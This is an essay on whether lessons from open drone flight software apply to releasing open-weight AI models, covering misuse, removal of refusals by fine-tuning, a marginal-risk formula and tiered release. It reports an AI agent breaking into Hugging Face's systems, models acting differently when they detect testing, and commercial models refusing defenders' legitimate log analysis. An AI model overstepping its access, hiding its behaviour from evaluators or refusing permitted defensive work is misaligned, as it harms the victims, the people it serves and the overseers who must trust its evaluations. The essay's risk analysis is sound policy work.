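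Research on safeguards depends on openness more directly. Black and colleagues did not help build Evo 2, and they could retrain it and measure which capabilities returned only because they had its weights. The flaw they found affects every copy already downloaded, but developers of future models like it can now plan for it.

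## Which lessons apply to open-weight model releases

Meta and ArduPilot's developers both learned that they had little control over misuse once other people had copies of their work. Other findings from the drone cases apply less well to AI models, mainly because a model has far more uses than an autopilot.

| Finding from the drone cases | Counterpart in AI | Does the lesson apply? |
|---|---|---|
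| Developers could not recall published flight code | Nobody can recall downloaded weights | Yes |
| Licences and weapons rules did not bind armies | Meta's ban did not stop Chinese military researchers | Yes, unless a court can reach the user |
| Programmers removed geofences and failsafes | Fine-tuning removes refusals | Yes, and it takes less effort |
| Armed groups could use closed drones instead | Attackers could use closed models instead | Partly, because companies can turn away users of hosted models |
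| Governments could control parts more easily than code | Governments can control AI chips more easily than weights | Mostly for training |
| Both sides in Ukraine improved the same software | Attackers and defenders can run the same model | Yes, but it is unclear who gains more |

### What happens after a release

An open autopilot can keep improving without its original developers. Russian and Ukrainian programmers both built on Betaflight, and either group could have carried on if the project had closed. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that outsiders cannot develop a model in this way if they have only its weights. They can fine-tune it, but they would need the training data and code to rebuild it with a better design. The paper argues that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

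An AI developer that stops publishing withholds more than ArduPilot's developers could have withheld in 2018, because other programmers could have written the missing autopilot features themselves. If Meta had stopped publishing after Llama 2, the model's users would have had to wait for another wealthy company to release a better one, although several soon did.

Use restrictions are even easier to lose in AI than in flight software. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that the restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the result. The next user of a modified Meta model may break Meta's rules without having seen them.

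Safeguards disappear in a similar way. The framework describes four groups of people who might misuse a model, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer. Once one capable team has removed the refusals, ordinary users can download the altered model. Anyone who modifies a model can post it online, whereas the Russian volunteers who modified DJI's firmware kept it on their own server and needed hundreds of service centres to install it.

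The comparison with drones is weakest for closed substitutes. A DJI quadcopter was a good substitute for an open drone because DJI had little control over it after the sale. A hosted model is a poorer substitute for an open one because the company can refuse requests and close accounts. The best substitute is another open-weight model, so the risk of a release depends heavily on how far the new model is ahead of other open models.

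The gap between open and closed models gives some idea of this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on one index of hacking ability, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, after measuring six to ten months through most of 2025.

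*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) described what open models might do next. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models, which are closed, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute tested them with their safeguards against hacking disabled, and anyone could disable the safeguards of an open model. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the same amount of time, a comparable model could be free to download by the middle of 2027. Publishing one now would probably add far more risk than publishing one then.

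### Who gains from access

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves, so the evidence never left the company.

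AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that such refusals could drive customers to Chinese models. A hosted model could also have done the job if its provider had arranged special emergency access, as Commey suggests. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted private model in reserve. The incident shows that open models can help defenders, but one case can't establish that they help defenders more than they help attackers.

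Commey also asks whom a developer delays by withholding a model. An intelligence agency might steal a similar model or train its own on a hosted model's answers, while a small hospital has to wait for somebody to publish one. If the members of a group wait *w* years on average for a substitute, and their chance of getting one stays constant over time, the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−t/w).

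In Commey's example, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute for the model, and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the two groups were the same size, more defenders than attackers would have access at that point only because the model was published at the start.

Casual attackers may have no other way to get such a model, so nearly all of them would benefit from a release. Commey does not conclude that publishing is better, and nobody has measured the waiting times. But a developer that withholds a model to gain time should be able to name the attackers it expects to slow down and the defenders who will use the time.

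Defenders also need more than access, because a hospital becomes safer only when somebody has found a flaw, written a patch and installed it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that an attacker needs only one successful attack, and cites early polling in which experts thought attackers might have the advantage, at least in the short term. The race to update drone firmware in Ukraine suggests that speed will matter here too. Ukraine did well partly because its programmers, soldiers and manufacturers worked together more closely than most hospitals and their software suppliers do.

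### Why the drone record may be too reassuring

An autopilot does one job, while a general AI model might help with several problems at once. For Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service also needed explosives, smugglers and skilled pilots, which ArduPilot did not supply. A general model can write software and explain technical subjects, and a future one might teach novices some of what Mali's separatists reportedly learned on their 30-day course. Open flight code was rarely the deciding factor in the drone cases because the groups usually lacked something else. A model could be the deciding factor if it provided what a group lacked.

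Attacks with drones also use up hardware, and somebody has to build every FPV drone. By contrast, the same computer can run a model again and again. Commey cites estimates of what the AI Security Institute's long hacking tests would cost at advertised prices: about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of a basic FPV drone would pay for more than 250 attempts with the DeepSeek model. (Most of those attempts might fail, and the estimates leave out the attacker's own time.)

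Biological weapons are more like drones in this respect, because even someone with excellent instructions needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Governments can therefore still intervene at the physical steps, for instance by requiring companies that make custom DNA to check the sequences customers order.

The largest difference is how much harm one successful attack can do. A small drone can't carry much explosive. US officials attributed little more than a dozen deaths to the Islamic State's whole bombing campaign, and the 117 drones in Spider's Web destroyed about a dozen aircraft. By contrast, a disease can spread between people, and malicious software can spread between computers. Armies survived the first drone attacks and then developed jammers and other defences, but learning by trial and error would be a terrible plan if the first error could kill a million people.

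AI developers have an important advantage over autopilot developers because they can look for dangerous abilities before a release. A test of ArduPilot in 2009 would have shown that it could fly a model plane, which everybody already knew. The danger depended on what people would later attach to the plane. British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) four days before the weights came out. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack.

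Four days leaves little time to act on a bad test result, and a good result is hard to interpret. The *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian politicians that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Developers should therefore treat a bad result as a good reason not to publish, and a good result as only one piece of evidence in favour of publishing.

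### Are AI chips easier to control than drone parts?

Hardware is easier to control for training AI models than for building drones. Training a leading model takes a large number of advanced chips, and very few companies make suitable ones, whereas more than 40 manufacturers make boards for PX4 alone. A data centre full of chips is also harder to hide than a box of motors. The United States has used this advantage against China, though not consistently. In January 2026, according to Commey, it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chips and less advanced ones case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

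These controls did not stop Moonshot from training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, an American official, alleged that the company had used Nvidia chips in breach of the export rules. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary from late July, says that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly responded. If Kratsios is right, chips got past the controls, as drone parts did. If he is wrong, Moonshot trained one of the strongest open-weight models without breaking the rules. Either way, as Commey points out, chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it already has.

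Chips also limit who can run the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3. The company itself ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched the model, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights helped it get round this limit, because any company with enough chips could then host Kimi K3 for its own customers, who needed only an internet connection.

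Smaller models weaken the limit further, because an attacker may not need the best model available. DeepSeek published R1 together with six smaller models trained to imitate it.

Drone parts may be a better point of control after a release than chips are. Each FPV attack uses up another set of motors, so a group that can't buy motors eventually has to stop. A chip stays usable for years and can run any model small enough for it. Governments could make large-scale misuse harder by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power, but this wouldn't stop someone from misusing a small model at home.

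### A formula for marginal risk

A simple formula for marginal risk separates the points on which people disagree:

**Marginal risk = (extra capable actors × chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm per success) − harm prevented**

The extra actors are only those who could not have carried out the attack without the release. The two profiles below and all their numbers are invented. They include deaths but no other harms or benefits.

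| | Invented profile A: flight software | Invented profile B: AI model with strong biology skills |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capable actors | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chance that each one tries in a given year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 25% | 0.2% |
| Deaths per success | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected successes per year | 50 | 0.001 |
| Expected deaths caused per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deaths prevented per year | 20 | 300 |
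| **Marginal risk per year** | **80 deaths** | **700 deaths** |

The flight software leads to about one successful attack a week, which would be constantly in the news. The model leads to one every thousand years on average, so there is a 99% chance of none in its first ten years. A government that judged the two by their records would wrongly restrict the flight software instead of the model, whose marginal risk is almost nine times as high.

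The result for the model depends almost entirely on guesses. If an attempt had a 0.02% chance of success instead of 0.2%, the model would cause 100 expected deaths a year and prevent 300, so publishing it would save lives on balance. No test can reliably distinguish between such small probabilities, so two experts could agree about everything else in the table and still reach opposite conclusions about the release.

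The benefit of withholding a model also depends on how soon others will release an equally capable one. If another company will do so in six months, withholding the model in profile B avoids only half a year of risk, or 350 expected deaths. If an equally capable open model already exists, the number of extra actors is close to zero and withholding achieves almost nothing. The formula also counts a million deaths in one disaster as no worse than a million separate deaths. If a disaster on that scale could cause wider collapse, it deserves more weight.

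### Risk assessment, restricted access and red lines for robotics

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, look for a middle course for open robotics. Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin studies autonomous weapons at a peace research institute in Stockholm. They want universities to teach students about dual-use risks, and funders and journals to reward researchers who assess those risks. They would also restrict access to the riskiest code and define "red lines" for uses that roboticists should refuse to support.

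Their examples of misuse include the Islamic State's use of QGround, an open-source ground station program, though the group's bombing campaign relied on closed quadcopters. They also recommend systematically recording real cases of misuse, which would help settle such questions.

For the risk assessment, they suggest scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two. They rank drone flight software above an open-source surgical robot, because people are more likely to misuse it and could do more harm with it. Finished, well-documented code is riskier than a theoretical paper. Depending on the score, researchers might publish as planned, take precautions, warn others or keep the work private. Researchers should also weigh the benefits and consult people outside the project.

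This would be a sensible exercise for a robotics student, but the scale is too short for extreme harms. The flight software in profile A might score 3 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and the biology model 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity. Both would get an overall score of 3, despite the large difference in expected deaths. The same authors argue in IEEE Spectrum that harm from open robotics is probably more likely than harm from nuclear or biological research, which takes far more resources to misuse. That may be true, but risk also depends on severity.

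Under the restricted-access plan, people who wanted high-risk code would have to prove their identity and say how they intended to use it. Companies that make synthetic genes already ask this of customers. The main problem is that an open-source licence would let the first approved user publish the code. Restricting access to ArduPilot now would also be pointless, since copies are already widely available.

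Righetti and Boulanin could fairly reply that they don't want to close existing projects and call indiscriminate closure "very damaging". Restrictions might still work for new software, such as a program that lets armed drones coordinate their attacks, if its developers chose a licence that forbade sharing. The software would then not be open source, but its developers might accept that.

Red lines would be harder to agree on. Holybro and CubePilot took opposite positions on military customers, and both can give moral reasons. Righetti and Boulanin admit that such judgements are subjective and that voluntary rules may have no legal force. They suggest starting with whatever people can agree on, and point out that governments that still disagree about autonomous weapons adopted some general principles in 2019.

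### Tiered release for AI models

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Most models would remain free to download. For a more dangerous model with scientific value, the developer would check researchers' credentials before giving them the weights, much as the UK Biobank does with health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated system in which they can experiment with the model without copying it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also proposes keeping its two lower tiers open but never publishing the weights of top-tier models.

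Restricted access suits AI models better than flight software, because one company holds all copies of the weights until it decides to share them. Restricted access can still fail, as it did when somebody leaked the first Llama's weights. A sandbox is safer because users never get a copy of the weights, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants to run the model on its own computers.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. The danger threshold is lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection after release. The threshold also depends on how well society could cope with misuse. A model that is too dangerous today might become acceptable once hospitals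 have better security or governments can detect outbreaks sooner.

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The time between stages varies greatly among developers. After announcing GPT-2, OpenAI waited 264 days to publish the largest version, while Moonshot published Kimi K3 within 11 days of announcing it.

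A less cautious competitor can make any tiered system irrelevant. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risks, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but Anthropic's caution gave R1's users no way to know whether it was.

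A supporter of tiered release can answer that even a short delay helps if people use it well. Commey's condition for this is demanding, because the selected defenders must install their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Eleven days would rarely be enough for a hospital to do this, but several months might be. The developer would also have to include the maintainers of small but widely used programs, who are easy to leave off a list of security partners.

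Competitors may also become more cautious. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for security and control. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. An American developer therefore can't assume that Chinese companies will always publish models as good as its own, or that they will stop.

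Özcan and colleagues accept that their system could eventually keep the most capable models from most of the world. They think this might be the safest course, especially if governments and independent experts agreed on it. People in countries that had no part in the decision would have good reason to object.

### The case for broad openness

Supporters of broad openness worry about that outcome. They argue that published weights spread power beyond a few companies and countries, and let people adapt models to languages and professions that large developers neglect. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 to 95 billion a year to the EU economy. The estimate covers much more than AI, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about open-weight models.

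Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also argued that open models may be safer than closed ones because many more people can look for their faults. That has worked well for open-source software, but Nobel and colleagues find the argument only partly convincing for models. Someone who finds a security bug in ArduPilot can usually trace the cause and submit a correction. With a model, users might notice that it overuses the word "delve" and guess that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they can't check the data or correct the original model.

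If developers published the training data and code along with the weights, outsiders could investigate the causes of a fault and, if they had the money, train a better version. But Nobel and colleagues observe that withholding the data may also make misuse harder, so publishing it could make the model easier to turn into something dangerous.

A more serious objection to openness is that having many people look for faults can't undo a disaster. Supporters can reply that secrecy has dangers too. The model behind the attack on Hugging Face was closed, and its developer had failed to contain it. Thieves might also steal closed weights, and a government or company with exclusive control of a very powerful model could abuse it. These are good reasons to supervise developers of closed models, but they don't make it safe to publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

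The argument for openness is much stronger for ordinary models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends only light checks for models well behind the best closed ones, and *MAIAM* applies its restrictions only to the most advanced models. A general ban would remove useful models and do little about dangerous ones. The commentary on Kimi K3 argues that an American ban on Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage, because everyone else could still download them.

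Developers' preferences are poor evidence about which models' weights should be released. Commey points out that a company selling access to a closed model profits from withholding the weights, whether or not this makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights may attract customers or weaken a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Both should have to show their test results and assumptions about attackers to someone with no stake in the decision.
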